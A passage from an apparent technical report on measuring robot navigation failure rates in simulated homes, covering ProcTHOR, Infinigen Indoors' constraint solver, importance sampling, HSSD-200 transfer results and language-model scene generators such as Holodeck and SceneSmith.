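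Adjusting ProcTHOR's parameters can't correct some errors. ProcTHOR furnishes each room independently, so little connects the rooms of a house besides the floor plan, the object models, the colours and b_house. In a real home, the rooms also share occupants. Suppose that one kitchen in ten and one bedroom in ten have so much furniture on the floor that they badly slow a robot down, and that the robot runs out of time only when it has to cross two such rooms. If crowding in the kitchen and bedroom is independent, the robot runs out of time in 1% of homes. If the same families crowd both rooms, it could run out of time in as many as 10%. The generator could match a survey perfectly on each room separately and still get this rate wrong. To get the combination right, it would need a variable for who lives in the house, which it doesn't have.

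## Infinigen Indoors: houses found by a constraint solver

Infinigen Indoors is a house generator that Princeton University researchers released in 2024. It runs on the 3D graphics software Blender and extends Infinigen, an earlier generator of natural landscapes. The user describes what an acceptable room looks like and a program searches for one, whereas ProcTHOR makes random choices with probabilities set by its designers.

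Infinigen Indoors also generates the furniture, rather than picking each object from a library of finished models as ProcTHOR does. It has a small program for each type of object, which draws random numbers for features such as seat width or lamp height and builds a new object from them. Many of these numbers vary continuously, so there is no fixed list of chairs.

### How the solver builds a room

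The generator starts with a graph that records each room's type and which rooms connect. A first search turns the graph into a floor plan with walls, doors and windows. According to Princeton Vision & Learning Lab's *CHANGELOG*, this stage has used the same constraint language as the furniture stage since version 1.8.0.

In that language, a hard constraint is a condition that the room should meet, and a score term rewards or penalises an arrangement by degree. For example, a user could require every dining table to have two to four chairs and add a score term that favours chairs facing the table.

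The solver arranges large furniture first, then medium-sized objects such as chairs and paintings, then small ones. It uses simulated annealing, which makes random changes and keeps some of them. The changes can be discrete, such as adding or removing an object, or continuous, such as sliding or turning one.

Suppose the room has a dining table with one chair. The solver proposes a second chair. That would satisfy the hard constraint, so the solver accepts it. Next it proposes turning a chair to face the wall. The number of broken hard constraints stays the same, so the decision depends on the score. The solver always accepts an improvement. If the change makes the penalty worse by Δ, the solver accepts it with probability

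exp(−Δ/T)

where T is a number called the temperature. For Δ = 0.5, the probability is 61% at a temperature of 1 and 0.7% at a temperature of 0.1. Accepting some bad changes lets the solver escape dead ends, such as a sofa that has to pass through a worse position to reach a better one. The temperature falls during the search, so towards the end the solver accepts almost nothing but improvements. It stops after a set number of steps.

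### Eighteen minutes per room

The search is slow. The official tutorial, Princeton Vision & Learning Lab's *Hello Room*, lists about 8 minutes of processor time for a dining room and 13 for a bathroom, using a setting that reduces the number of search steps and lowers quality somewhat. An empty floor plan takes 34 seconds. The tutorial gives no figure for a whole furnished home, only a warning that it will take a long time.

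In *ProcFunc*, Raistrick, Kayan and colleagues (2026) compared the speed of Infinigen Indoors, which they had helped to develop, with that of their newer room generator. On four processor cores, Infinigen Indoors took 17.9 minutes to make a furnished room with 32 objects on average. An unfurnished room took half a minute, so nearly all the time went on making and placing objects. A furnished room with highly detailed surfaces took 279 minutes.

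At 17.9 minutes each, 10,000 rooms would take that machine 124 days, compared with about an hour for ProcTHOR's 10,000 whole houses. The million rooms needed to measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 34 years. The work can be split across many machines, but few laboratories would pay for it.

Infinigen's developers mainly want training data for computer vision, and they test their generators for that purpose. Raistrick and colleagues used their newer generator to make 50,000 pairs of images and trained a network on them to judge depth. On Booster, a standard test set, 9.2% of the network's estimates were off by more than two pixels, compared with 10.0% after training on a rival collection of a million pairs. To make the training data more useful, they had filled the rooms with randomly placed floating objects. Real homes don't look like that, so good results on such tests are not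 evidence that the generator's frequencies are realistic.

### Missing furniture

The solver can also run out of steps before it has met every request. In *RoomCraft*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that Infinigen Indoors frequently drops furniture the user asked for because it can't resolve conflicts over space. They wrote equivalent instructions for Infinigen and their own system and show six examples. In one, Infinigen's room lacks the requested armchairs, coffee table and books. In another, a floor lamp stands in front of the bed when it should be beside it.

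RoomCraft is a competing system, and Zhou and colleagues give examples of missing furniture without reporting how often it happened. Objects stuck out of the room or into each other in 21.6% of Infinigen's layouts and 19.3% of RoomCraft's, a small difference. Infinigen scored 75.3 for sensible furniture orientation, and RoomCraft scored 89.3.

Leaving out furniture would bias a failure rate, because the solver is most likely to run out of space in small, full rooms. If the instructions call for a crowded living room in 10% of houses and the solver leaves something out in half of those, only 5% of the finished houses are as crowded as intended. The robot then encounters fewer of the rooms where it is most likely to get stuck.

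The changelog has no reply to RoomCraft, but it lists fixes for related faults. Until version 1.8.1, a bug made the solver ignore some hard constraints, including minimum distances. Version 1.9.0 fixed televisions that faced backwards.

### Where the frequencies come from

Constraints determine which arrangements are acceptable but not how common each one is, a more basic problem that would remain even if the solver always met every constraint.

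Suppose the only rule is that a dining table must have two to four chairs, and at each step the solver proposes adding or removing a chair with equal probability. Once the rule is satisfied, the solver rejects any change that would break it. Suppose also that a robot fails in 1% of rooms with two chairs, 2% with three and 6% with four.

| How the solver runs | Two chairs | Three chairs | Four chairs | Failure rate |
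|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with no chairs, stops once the rule is satisfied | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| The same, but makes two more proposals | 50% | 25% | 25% | 2.5% |
| The same, but continues for a very long time | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.0% |
| Continues for a very long time, proposing additions twice as often as removals | 14% | 29% | 57% | 4.1% |
| Starts with four chairs, stops once the rule is satisfied | 0% | 0% | 100% | 6.0% |

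All these rooms satisfy the same rule, but the failure rate varies by a factor of six depending on where the search starts, which mix of proposals it uses and when it stops. Programmers usually choose these settings to make the search fast, without considering how many chairs people own.

After a long enough search, an acceptable arrangement with penalty L would appear with probability proportional to exp(−L/T) if the temperature T stayed fixed, the solver proposed every change as often as its reverse, and it could reach every acceptable arrangement. Infinigen's solver doesn't meet these conditions, because it lowers the temperature, works in stages and stops after a limited number of steps.

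Lowering the temperature also favours the arrangements with the best scores, but real living rooms are rarely optimal in this sense. For example, an armchair can block half a doorway for years because nobody moves it. The solver will tend to remove such awkward arrangements unless the user writes constraints that call for them.

To find out how often Infinigen Indoors puts a plant on a table, one has to generate many rooms and count, whereas one can calculate how often ProcTHOR tries to do so from its published formula.

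That count may be wrong after the next update. Version 1.5.0 added settings for clutter and made the most cluttered and slowest indoor scenes less extreme. Version 1.8.1 reduced the time spent solving for small objects. Version 1.9.1 switched off multistorey houses by default, so a user who upgraded and kept the defaults would no longer get houses with stairs. Princeton Vision & Learning Lab cites no data on real homes for any of these changes, and at least one was partly meant to increase speed. A failure rate computed with Infinigen Indoors is hard to interpret without the version number and settings.

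### Weighting the random inputs

Importance sampling could save a lot of computing when each room takes 18 minutes. But the usual weight, p(x)/q(x), requires the probability of a finished house, which nobody can calculate when a solver produces the house.

Let u stand for all the random numbers that the program draws in one run, and G(u) for the house it makes from them. The probability of a particular house x is the total probability of all the runs that produce it:

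g(x) = Σ p(u), summed over every u for which G(u) = x

For continuous inputs, the sum becomes an integral. The solver can reach the same room through a vast number of sequences of accepted and rejected changes, so the sum can't be calculated in practice. Statisticians call such a distribution implicit: you can draw samples from it but can't calculate its density at a given point. ProcTHOR is closer to having an explicit density, one that can be calculated, because its draws have published probabilities and mostly correspond to visible features of the house. But its finished houses can also arise in more than one way, and its validator rejects some of them.

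Fortunately, the failure rate doesn't require g(x). It is also an average over the random inputs:

μ = Σ p(u) F(G(u))

The distribution p(u) is known, because the programmers chose it. Engineers can therefore draw the inputs from another distribution q(u), run the generator as usual, and weight each result by p(u)/q(u).

The second row of the chair table is small enough to show this in full. The solver has reached two chairs and makes two more proposals, and a fair coin decides each one. The tables would be more crowded if the coin were biased to propose an addition two times out of three.

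| Proposals | Final number of chairs | Probability with the fair coin | Probability with the biased coin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, add | 4 | 1/4 | 4/9 | 0.5625 |
| Add, remove | 2 | 1/4 | 2/9 | 1.125 |
| Remove, add | 3 | 1/4 | 2/9 | 1.125 |
| Remove, remove | 2 | 1/4 | 1/9 | 2.25 |

Multiplying the biased probability, the weight and the robot's failure rate in each row, then adding the results, gives 1.5% + 0.25% + 0.5% + 0.25% = 2.5%, which matches the failure rate with the fair coin. Two of the runs end with two chairs but have different weights. The calculation does not use the overall probability of a room with two chairs, which would be infeasible to compute for a real solver.

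The biased coin reduces the number of rooms needed for a given precision by about 10%. But if the bias is stronger and the coin proposes an addition 80% of the time, it takes a third more rooms than the fair coin, because the rare run with two removals then has a weight of 6.25.

This gets much worse when a program draws many random numbers, because their weights are multiplied together. Suppose a run includes 100 coin tosses, and each coin's probability of heads is raised from 50% to 60%. Even if the tosses have no effect on the robot, the weights become so uneven that 10,000 runs are equivalent to only about 170 unweighted ones. So it is better to bias only the few inputs that matter. For all the others, p and q are equal and cancel out of the weight.

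Some programs pick a random position for an object and try again if it doesn't fit. If engineers bias the choice of position, they have to include the failed attempts in the weight, because the bias also changes how often attempts fail.

### When a small change produces a different house

Engineers usually don't know in advance which inputs matter. The cross-entropy method, which O'Kelly and colleagues used for highway driving, learns this from the most dangerous cases found so far. It works best when inputs similar to a dangerous one also tend to be dangerous.

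A constraint solver can easily break that pattern. Suppose a robot gets stuck between a sofa and a bookcase. If one early random number changes slightly, the sofa ends up ten centimetres to the left, the bookcase no longer fits beside it, and the solver puts the bookcase against another wall. Every later proposal then applies to a different room, and the robot may no longer get stuck. Random seeds, the integers that users supply to get different houses, are even less useful for searching, because adjacent seeds such as 0 and 1 produce unrelated random numbers.

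A more promising approach is to bias a few general settings, such as the amount of clutter, and leave the solver's random numbers alone. Requesting more toys should make crowded floors more common, even though nobody can predict any particular room. The user first has to choose a base distribution for the setting, since a fixed value has no probability to weight.

Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) try to make the search itself easier in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*. A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns a smooth, reversible mapping between complicated data and a simple bell-shaped distribution. The space of the simple distribution is called the latent space. Kruse and colleagues trained flows on the outcomes of simulations, such as a vehicle's final position and heading, then searched for failures in the latent space and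 mapped the results back. Because the mapping is reversible, the flow also gives an explicit density for each outcome.

They tested this on a wheeled robot, a racing car drifting round a corner and an F-16 fighter pulling out of a dive, and compared the estimates with failure probabilities from at least a million ordinary simulations. These are the relative errors for the cross-entropy method, with standard deviations over repeated trials:

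| System | Reference failure probability | Error when searching the latent space | Error when searching the original space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 0.72% | +48% ± 7.5% | −54% ± 27% |
| Racing car | 0.62% | −4.0% ± 1.1% | −1.0% ± 66% |
| F-16 | 0.43% | −61.5% ± 0.1% | −100% ± 0% |

For the racing car, the latent search was clearly better. The estimates from the original space were close to the truth on average but varied enormously between trials. For the F-16, the search in the original space missed essentially all of the failure probability, and the latent search missed more than half. The latent estimates also agreed with one another almost perfectly, so repeating the experiment would not have revealed the error. Some of this error may come from how Kruse and colleagues define failure, by drawing an ellipsoid around a set of example failures.

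Houses would be even harder to model with a flow. The F-16 data had 12 continuous numbers per flight, and Kruse and colleagues left out a discrete engine variable. A furnished room has a varying number of objects and discrete features, such as whether a door is present. The F-16 flow also needed a million simulated flights for training, and generating a million rooms with Infinigen Indoors would take the same 34 years of computing that importance sampling was supposed to avoid. Any rate computed with the flow would also be a rate under the flow's approximation of the generator, which adds a second surrogate to the first.

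### A new version with explicit draws

The generator's developers may have a simpler solution. Princeton Vision & Learning Lab's *Infinigen 2.0* is a complete rewrite that arranges furniture differently. According to the changelog, one of its room generators chooses among dining and sofa arrangements with set weights, then culls some objects. Culling could presumably still remove requested furniture, but each arrangement has a stated probability of being chosen, as in ProcTHOR.

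The rewrite is based on ProcFunc, a programming library that Raistrick and colleagues describe. The library requires every function that makes random choices to receive its source of random numbers explicitly. A tracer can then list the distributions of the random parameters without running the slow 3D operations. Raistrick and colleagues intend the tracer for controlling and optimising datasets, but the same list would help an engineer choose which inputs to bias and calculate the weights.

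Their room generator is also roughly 23 times as fast as Infinigen Indoors, making a furnished room with about 60 objects in 0.77 minutes. A million such rooms would take about a year and a half on the same four cores, or under a week on a hundred four-core machines, so plain Monte Carlo becomes feasible for fairly rare failures.

Infinigen 2.0 is still a preview with a limited set of objects, although its third alpha release added furnished houses of three to eight rooms. The Princeton Vision & Learning Lab gives no source for the weights of the furniture arrangements. Someone who had counted dining tables and sofas in real living rooms could replace these weights directly. In the older version, they would have to adjust the constraints, run the solver for days and recount the furniture in the generated rooms.

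## HSSD-200: one policy scored in five sets of homes

ProcTHOR and Infinigen furnish houses by rule. Another approach is to copy real houses. The Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset, or HSSD-200, contains 211 houses that people furnished by hand in Floorplanner, a web tool for interior design. Most of the layouts are estate agents' re-creations of real houses. Professional artists made the 18,656 object models, most of which match a real brand's product. Khanna, Mao and colleagues (2023) describe the collection in *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)*. They also trained robots in several collections of homes and scored them in others, which gives data on how much a failure rate depends on the homes.

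HSSD-200 is a fixed collection of 211 houses, with no program to generate more. An unweighted failure rate over the collection gives each house a probability of 1/211. Even if the houses were a random sample, a type that makes up 1 in 1,000 real homes would have only a 19% chance of appearing among them, and running more trials in the same houses wouldn't raise that chance. Engineers can edit the houses because every object is a separate model, but if they scatter toys on the floors, they have to decide how many, which again means setting probabilities by hand.

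### Is HSSD closer to real homes?

Khanna and colleagues argue that HSSD is closer to real homes than ProcTHOR is. They base the comparison mainly on two collections of scanned homes, MP3D and HM3DSem. *Habitat-Matterport 3D Semantics Dataset* (Yadav, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2023) describes HM3DSem, the part of HM3D in which annotators labelled the objects. Neither collection is a random sample of homes, and 14 of the 216 HM3DSem scans are offices, restaurants or shops.

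These are the averages per scene. The objects per square metre come from dividing the first row by the third.

| Statistic | ProcTHOR | HSSD | HM3DSem | MP3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 74.7 | 329.7 | 327.5 | 565.0 |
| Object categories | 40.5 | 61.5 | 103.9 | 95.5 |
| Navigable area (m²) | 67.4 | 252.2 | 114.4 | 328.4 |
| Objects per m² of navigable area | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Navigation complexity | 10.0 | 13.7 | 9.7 | 12.8 |
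| Clutter score | 5.2 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

HSSD and HM3DSem have almost the same number of objects per house, and ProcTHOR has less than a quarter as many. But HSSD houses are more than twice as large as the HM3DSem scans, so they have far fewer objects per square metre. Their object density is closer to ProcTHOR's than to HM3DSem's.

The counts also depend on what annotators treat as an object. Yadav and colleagues found about 108,000 objects in the 216 scans after leaving out walls, doors and anything unidentified. That is 501 per scan, well above the 327.5 that Khanna and colleagues give for the public part of the same collection. In MP3D, annotators often lumped small things, such as the items on a piano, with the furniture under them.

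Navigable area is the floor area that a simulated robot can reach. ProcTHOR's average is closer than HSSD's to the average for the HM3DSem scans, in both difference and ratio. Khanna and colleagues prefer to compare whole distributions. ProcTHOR's areas cluster in a narrow range of small values, while those of the HSSD houses and the scans are more spread out, so HSSD has the more realistic spread.

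The navigation complexity of a house is the largest ratio of walking distance to straight-line distance between any two points in it. If two points are a metre apart on either side of a wall and the robot has to travel ten metres to get round it, their ratio is 10. ProcTHOR is close to HM3DSem on this measure, and HSSD is close to MP3D.

Ramakrishnan, Gokaslan and colleagues (2021) introduced the clutter score in *Habitat-Matterport 3D Dataset (HM3D)*. It is the total surface area of everything, including furniture and interior walls, within half a metre of the places a robot can go, divided by the navigable area. Because the score measures surface area rather than the number of small movable objects, a narrow empty corridor can score higher than a large room with socks all over the floor.

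ProcTHOR's clutter score is closer than HSSD's to those of both collections of scans, but this may have little to do with the homes themselves. Khanna and colleagues list five synthetic collections and three collections of scans, and the lowest synthetic score (4.8) is above the highest scan score (4.2). This may be because artists' models include the backs and undersides of furniture, which add surface area but which a scanner on a tripod never captures.

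HSSD is closer than ProcTHOR to HM3DSem on objects, categories and objects per square metre, while ProcTHOR is closer on the other three statistics. HSSD is closer to MP3D on everything except the clutter score. Anyone claiming that one set of houses is more realistic than another therefore needs to specify the statistic and the reference homes.

### Comparing images and arrangements

Khanna and colleagues also compared what a robot's camera would see. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) starts by passing two sets of images through a neural network that turns each image into a long list of numbers describing its content. It then summarises each set by the mean m of these lists and their covariance matrix C, which records how the numbers vary together:

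FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two sets with the same mean and covariance have an FID of zero. The kernel inception distance (KID) uses the same lists of numbers but doesn't reduce them to a mean and a covariance. It adds together the average similarity between images within each set, then subtracts twice the average similarity between images from different sets.

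HSSD images are closer to HM3D images than ProcTHOR images are, with an FID of 65.2 compared with 88.5 and a KID, in thousandths, of 57.0 compared with 78.0. HSSD is also closer to MP3D and to Gibson, a third collection of scans. The FID between HM3D and the other two collections is 18 to 25, so HSSD closes only about a third of the gap between ProcTHOR's FID and that of another collection of scans. Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured an FID of 11.2 even between real photographs from Gibson and MP3D.

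Both distances mix simulation error with scene-distribution error. Better lighting would lower the FID even if the homes stayed the same, while a more realistic share of small flats might hardly change it. As Khanna and colleagues note, the scores depend on both the collection and its renderer, and their renderer was simple and fast.

Object co-occurrence depends much less on rendering. Khanna and colleagues chose 28 types of object, such as beds, books, plates and shoes, and counted how often the centres of each pair were less than a metre apart. They ranked the pairs by frequency in each collection and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

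The correlation with HM3DSem is 0.083 for ProcTHOR and 0.219 for HSSD. With MP3D, it is 0.017 for ProcTHOR and 0.103 for HSSD. HSSD's correlations are higher but still low. Even at 0.219, the HSSD ranking accounts for only about 5% (0.219²) of the variation in the HM3DSem ranking. Two collections of real homes wouldn't agree perfectly either, so the correlation between HM3DSem and MP3D would be a useful benchmark.

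A coarser comparison gives higher scores. Khanna and colleagues grouped objects that tend to appear together, paired each group with its best match in the HM3DSem scans, and divided the number of shared objects by the number of distinct objects across both groups. The average overlap is 0.14 for ProcTHOR and 0.40 for HSSD. A robot that has learned from HSSD which objects appear together should therefore be somewhat better at choosing where to look in a real home than one that has learned this from ProcTHOR.

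### The same robot in five sets of homes

These comparisons can't show how much any difference matters to a robot, so Khanna and colleagues also tested a simulated wheeled robot, 88 centimetres tall. It had to find a bed, chair, sofa, television, plant or toilet using camera images and its own position and heading. To succeed, it had to stop within 10 centimetres of a spot from which the object was visible.

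Khanna and colleagues trained the same neural network separately in each collection, by reinforcement learning, and tested it in houses that it had not seen. All the tests ran in one simulator, Habitat, so differences between physics engines can't explain the results. These are the success rates, averaged over three training runs:

| Trained in | ProcTHOR | iTHOR | HSSD | HM3DSem | MP3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
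| ProcTHOR (10,000 houses) | 80.7% | 67.0% | 31.5% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| iTHOR | 29.8% | 78.1% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| HSSD (122 houses) | 9.6% | 27.5% | 54.8% | 19.2% | 14.4% |
| HM3DSem | – | – | – | 48.1% | 30.8% |
| MP3D | – | – | – | 32.0% | 32.1% |

The ProcTHOR-trained policy fails 19.3% of the time in ProcTHOR houses, 33.0% in iTHOR's single rooms, 68.5% in HSSD, 87.5% in HM3DSem and 91.7% in MP3D. Deitke and colleagues' ProcTHOR-trained policies had done similarly badly in HM3D.

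The ProcTHOR test set had 10,000 attempts in 1,000 unseen houses. If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be about 0.4 percentage points. A laboratory could confidently report a failure rate of 19.3%, even though the same policy's failure rate would be 68 percentage points higher in the HM3DSem scans.

The rates in scanned homes are less precise because they come from only 36 buildings in HM3DSem and 10 in MP3D. Khanna and colleagues report standard errors, but these cover variation between training runs, not variation from the choice of test buildings.

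Later papers have a similar problem. *HTCE* (2026) gives 95% intervals of ±2.1 to ±2.8 points for the usual test sets, using a formula that treats every attempt as independent. *BeliefMapNav* (2025) reports that the usual MP3D set has 2,195 attempts in 11 buildings, or about 200 per building. If outcomes in the same building have a correlation of only 0.05, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 199 × 0.05, or about 11. An interval of ±2.1 points then becomes about ±7, which matters when comparing similar policies but is far too small to explain a drop of 68 points.

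### ProcTHOR houses reverse the ranking

A buyer who chose between the ProcTHOR-trained and HSSD-trained policies by testing them in ProcTHOR houses would pick the worse one for scanned homes. In ProcTHOR houses, the ProcTHOR-trained policy succeeds 80.7% of the time and the HSSD-trained policy 9.6%. In the scanned homes of HM3DSem, the HSSD-trained policy does better, at 19.2% to 12.5%. It also does better in those of MP3D, at 14.4% to 8.3%, though one passage of the paper gives the HSSD-trained policy's rate there as 12.6%, which is still higher.

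The policies rank the same in HSSD houses as in the scans, but this is weak evidence that HSSD houses are a better test. The HSSD-trained policy has an advantage in them, just as the ProcTHOR-trained policy has in ProcTHOR. iTHOR isn't neutral either, because its rooms use the same object models as ProcTHOR's. The scans are fairer because neither policy trained in them, although HSSD images look more like scans than ProcTHOR images do. A different policy might do best in a physical home.

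The errors also have opposite signs. Compared with HM3DSem, success rates in ProcTHOR houses are 68 points too high for the ProcTHOR-trained policy and almost 10 points too low for the HSSD-trained policy. No single correction, such as subtracting 50 points from every ProcTHOR success rate, could fix both.

The HSSD-trained policy does worse in ProcTHOR houses than in the scans, even though ProcTHOR's open floors and lack of stairs should make navigation failure rates measured there too low. Presumably the houses look so different from the policy's training scenes that this outweighs the easier layout.

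### What the HM3DSem-trained policy reveals

The drop from 80.7% to 12.5% could have several causes. The policy may have learned the look of ProcTHOR's furniture, the rendering may differ, the scans may have defects, or the homes may be harder. The HM3DSem-trained policy is a useful control because it is tested on the same scans, defects included, but was trained on similar ones. It succeeds in 48.1% of attempts.

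The 68.2-point drop has two parts. The 35.6 points between 48.1% and 12.5% come from training in ProcTHOR instead of in similar scans. The other 32.6 points, between 80.7% and 48.1%, separate two policies, each tested in the kind of home it was trained in, which suggests that HM3DSem is harder in itself.

That second figure probably overestimates difficulty. The HM3DSem policy was trained on only 145 buildings, compared with 10,000 for ProcTHOR. In a similar experiment, Yadav and colleagues raised success in HM3DSem from 17.8% with 25 training buildings to 39.4% with 145, and the rate was still rising. More training buildings would probably have raised the control's success rate above 48.1%.

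On MP3D, the HM3DSem-trained policy succeeds 30.8% of the time and the MP3D-trained policy 32.1%, a difference within the noise between training runs. The HM3DSem-trained policy therefore seems to lose little from being unfamiliar with MP3D's scans, yet its success rate falls from 48.1% on HM3DSem to 30.8% on MP3D. Most of that 17-point drop probably comes from MP3D's larger buildings and poorer scans. The same robot can thus have very different failure rates in two collections of real interiors.

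After fine-tuning (further training) on HM3DSem's training scans, the ProcTHOR-trained policy reached a success rate of 48.3% and the HSSD-trained one 48.2%, compared with 48.1% for the policy trained only on HM3DSem. The original training houses now made almost no difference. But fine-tuning adapts a policy to the look, layouts and defects of scans all at once, so these results don't show which of them caused the earlier difference.

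Khanna and colleagues ruled out house size as the main reason for HSSD's advantage in training. They picked 122 ProcTHOR houses whose navigable areas matched those of the HSSD training houses as closely as possible. A policy trained in these ProcTHOR houses succeeded in 9.3% of attempts in HM3DSem, about half the HSSD-trained policy's rate. Selecting test houses in the same way would be a crude form of reweighting that requires only each house's navigable area, and it would show how much house size affects the measured failure rate.

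A failure rate also carries over better between sets of homes when the policy depends less on how its training homes looked. Khanna and colleagues tested only networks that turn images directly into movements. Yadav and colleagues tested both a network of this type, trained by reinforcement learning, and a modular policy, which detects objects, places them on a map and then plans a route. They trained each type separately in Gibson, MP3D and HM3DSem and tested it in HM3DSem. Depending on the training homes, the reinforcement-learning policy succeeded in 19.0% to 39.4% of attempts and the modular one in 50.8% to 55.6%.

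### Stairs and faulty labels

Khanna and colleagues examined 100 failures of the fine-tuned HSSD-trained policy in HM3DSem's scanned homes. In 33, the robot never explored the right part of the house, often because it kept circling the same area. In another 14, it started on a floor with no suitable object and had to change floors. The policy failed about 52% of the time, so these 14 cases correspond to roughly 7 percentage points of its failure rate.

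That part is purely scene-distribution error, because ProcTHOR has no stairs. *Room-Mediated Co-occurrence for Zero-Shot Object-Centric Semantic Navigation via Frontier Scoring* (2026) reports that 14.6% of HM3D's validation tasks require changing floors. A robot that can map only one floor will fail all of them.

In 6 of the 100 cases, the robot found a correct object that nobody had labelled, and the simulator counted a failure. This is simulation error, since the robot would have succeeded in the physical home. Scans can also have holes in walls and missing surfaces. Ramakrishnan and colleagues placed a virtual camera throughout each HM3D scan and marked a view as defective if more than 5% of its pixels were missing. In 440 of the 1,000 scans, at least 5% of views were defective. According to *ReMemNav* (2026), a later version of HM3D improved the geometry and the labels.

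Labels are less reliable when robots have to find more kinds of object. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *StopWatch*, checked an HM3D benchmark with 49 target names and removed 23% of the tasks, mostly because of missing or wrong labels. The benchmark also rejected a couch labeled "sofa". An exploration program that knew the objects' true positions succeeded in 72% of tasks under the official rules and in 96% after the corrections. A failure rate measured in scans can therefore be much too high, and is an imperfect stand-in for the rate in physical homes.

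### What has changed since 2023

The policies in the transfer table date from 2023, and robots have since become much better at the task. *AERR-Nav* (2026) reports success rates of 72.3% in HM3D and 47.9% in MP3D for a method with no training on the task. Many newer systems use vision-language models, which depend less on any one set of simulated houses because they have learned from vast numbers of images and captions.

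Liu and colleagues tested several systems in both HM3D and HSSD, with six target categories and faulty tasks removed:

| Policy | HM3D | HSSD |
|---|---|---|
| DAgRL, which learned to navigate in HM3D | 53.3% | 24.9% |
| VLFM, which had no navigation training | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| LightNav-0, a fine-tuned vision-language model | 77.7% | 62.9% |
| StopWatch, trained in HM3D, MP3D and HSSD | 83.6% | 81.2% |
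| StopWatch's policy, given the correct objects and distances | 90.4% | 90.9% |

DAgRL loses more than half its success rate in HSSD, but VLFM and StopWatch lose very little. The HSSD houses don't seem much harder than the HM3D scans for these six categories, so unfamiliarity probably explains most of DAgRL's loss. The last row supports this, since the gap disappears when the policy no longer has to recognise objects or judge distances itself.

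Rankings can still change with the homes. In tests with many more target categories, LightNav-0 beats VLFM by 8 points in HM3D and by 13.5 in MP3D, but VLFM leads by 3.5 in HSSD. VLFM's lead is small and comes from 43 houses, so it may not hold in others, but LightNav-0's clear advantage in scanned homes does not appear in HSSD.

Liu and colleagues also ran their exploration program in the many-category tests. The program never misidentifies an object, so its failures come almost entirely from the homes and the choice of tasks, not from unfamiliar furniture or poor rendering. It failed 3.9% of the time in HM3D, 18.6% in HSSD and 24.2% in MP3D. The homes' average navigable area increases in the same order, which makes sense because the robot has only 500 actions to complete a search.

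Size may not explain everything, because the tasks also differ. *EffiNav* (2026) found that the HM3D benchmark with many categories has many targets within four metres of the robot's starting point, whereas most targets in the standard HM3D test are three to six metres away. In ProcTHOR, where houses are small and short searches are common, the same program would probably rarely fail. That failure rate might be about right for small flats but would be too low for large houses.

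## Holodeck, SceneSmith and SceneBloom: houses designed by language models

People furnished the HSSD houses by hand, so there are only 211 of them. Newer generators use a language model to furnish houses and can produce as many as the budget allows. The user types a request such as "a bedroom", and the model selects the objects and their approximate positions. Language models have learned from text that a nightstand goes beside a bed. But this knowledge, like Infinigen's constraints, doesn't determine how common each arrangement should be.

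### Holodeck: constraints and a solver

*Holodeck* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. It extends AI2-THOR, the simulator behind ProcTHOR, and uses OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 first writes the corner coordinates of each rectangular room, then chooses the doors, windows and materials. Next it lists the objects, with a description and size for each, and a search program finds the closest matches among 51,464 3D models.

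GPT-4 picks from ten types of constraint on where the furniture goes, such as "near", "face to" and "in front of", and a solver works out the coordinates. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the coordinates directly in a test, people ranked the results no higher than random placement, because objects collided or stuck out of the room. The solver places one main object, such as the bed, and then searches for positions for the others. It never allows collisions, but it can break GPT-4's constraints if it has to. After 30 seconds it returns the layout that satisfies the most constraints. A room takes about three minutes and costs about $0.20.

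In a comparison of 120 pairs of rooms, people preferred Holodeck's room to ProcTHOR's 64.4% of the time. They saw one pair at a time, so the result is weak evidence about frequencies.

### SceneSmith: a designer, a critic and an orchestrator

Holodeck runs its steps once, in a fixed order. Later systems check their output and revise it. In *SceneWeaver* (2025), a language model selects a scene-building tool, evaluates the result and selects the next step. *SAGE* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two critics. One evaluates images of the room and suggests changes, and the other loads the room into a physics simulator and rejects any placement that makes objects collide or topple.

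*SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three agents, which all run on the language model GPT-5.2 but have different instructions. The designer adds and moves objects. The critic scores the result from 0 to 10 on qualities such as realism, functionality and completeness. The orchestrator decides whether to ask for another revision, and can restore an earlier version if the scores fall. The agents repeat this process for the floor plan, the furniture, the walls, the ceiling and finally the small objects.

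SceneSmith also makes most of its objects on demand. An image generator draws each object and another program turns the image into a 3D model. Cabinets and other objects with moving parts come from a library. A physics program then separates overlapping objects, lets everything settle under gravity and removes whatever has fallen over.

The rooms contain 71 objects on average, compared with 23 in Holodeck's rooms for the same 179 requests. The designer has a tool for scattering toys or laundry on the floor, where ProcTHOR mostly places large objects. But a room costs $13.98 on average and takes almost three and a half hours when eight graphics processors work on 25 rooms at once. At that rate, 10,000 rooms would cost about $140,000 and take 57 days.

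### SceneBloom: pictures compiled into 3D

*SceneBloom* (Liu, Qin and Wan, 2026) uses pictures to design rooms. A vision-language model, which can process both images and text, receives up to three similar rooms from a database as examples. It divides the new room into zones and lists the furniture for each. An image generator then draws each zone, with add-ons trained to make the furniture match 3D models in SceneBloom's library.

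Other programs estimate where each pictured object would stand in three dimensions. The estimates contain errors, so furniture may overlap or face the wrong way. The vision-language model records the relations shown in the picture, such as a chair facing a desk, so that these errors can be repaired without losing the arrangement. A program that Liu and colleagues call a compiler then separates the overlapping pieces, assembles the zones into a room, and turns or shifts furniture to restore those relations. Finally, the vision-language model chooses objects for the walls and furniture tops. The whole process takes 2.7 minutes.

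If the zones don't fit, the compiler enlarges the room, so the finished houses, like Infinigen's, can have fewer cramped rooms than the plans did.

### Prompts as a sampling rule

The distribution of houses from any of these systems has two parts. Let t be a prompt, π(t) the share of runs that use it, and g(x | t) the probability that the generator turns it into house x. Then

g(x) = Σ π(t) g(x | t), summed over all prompts

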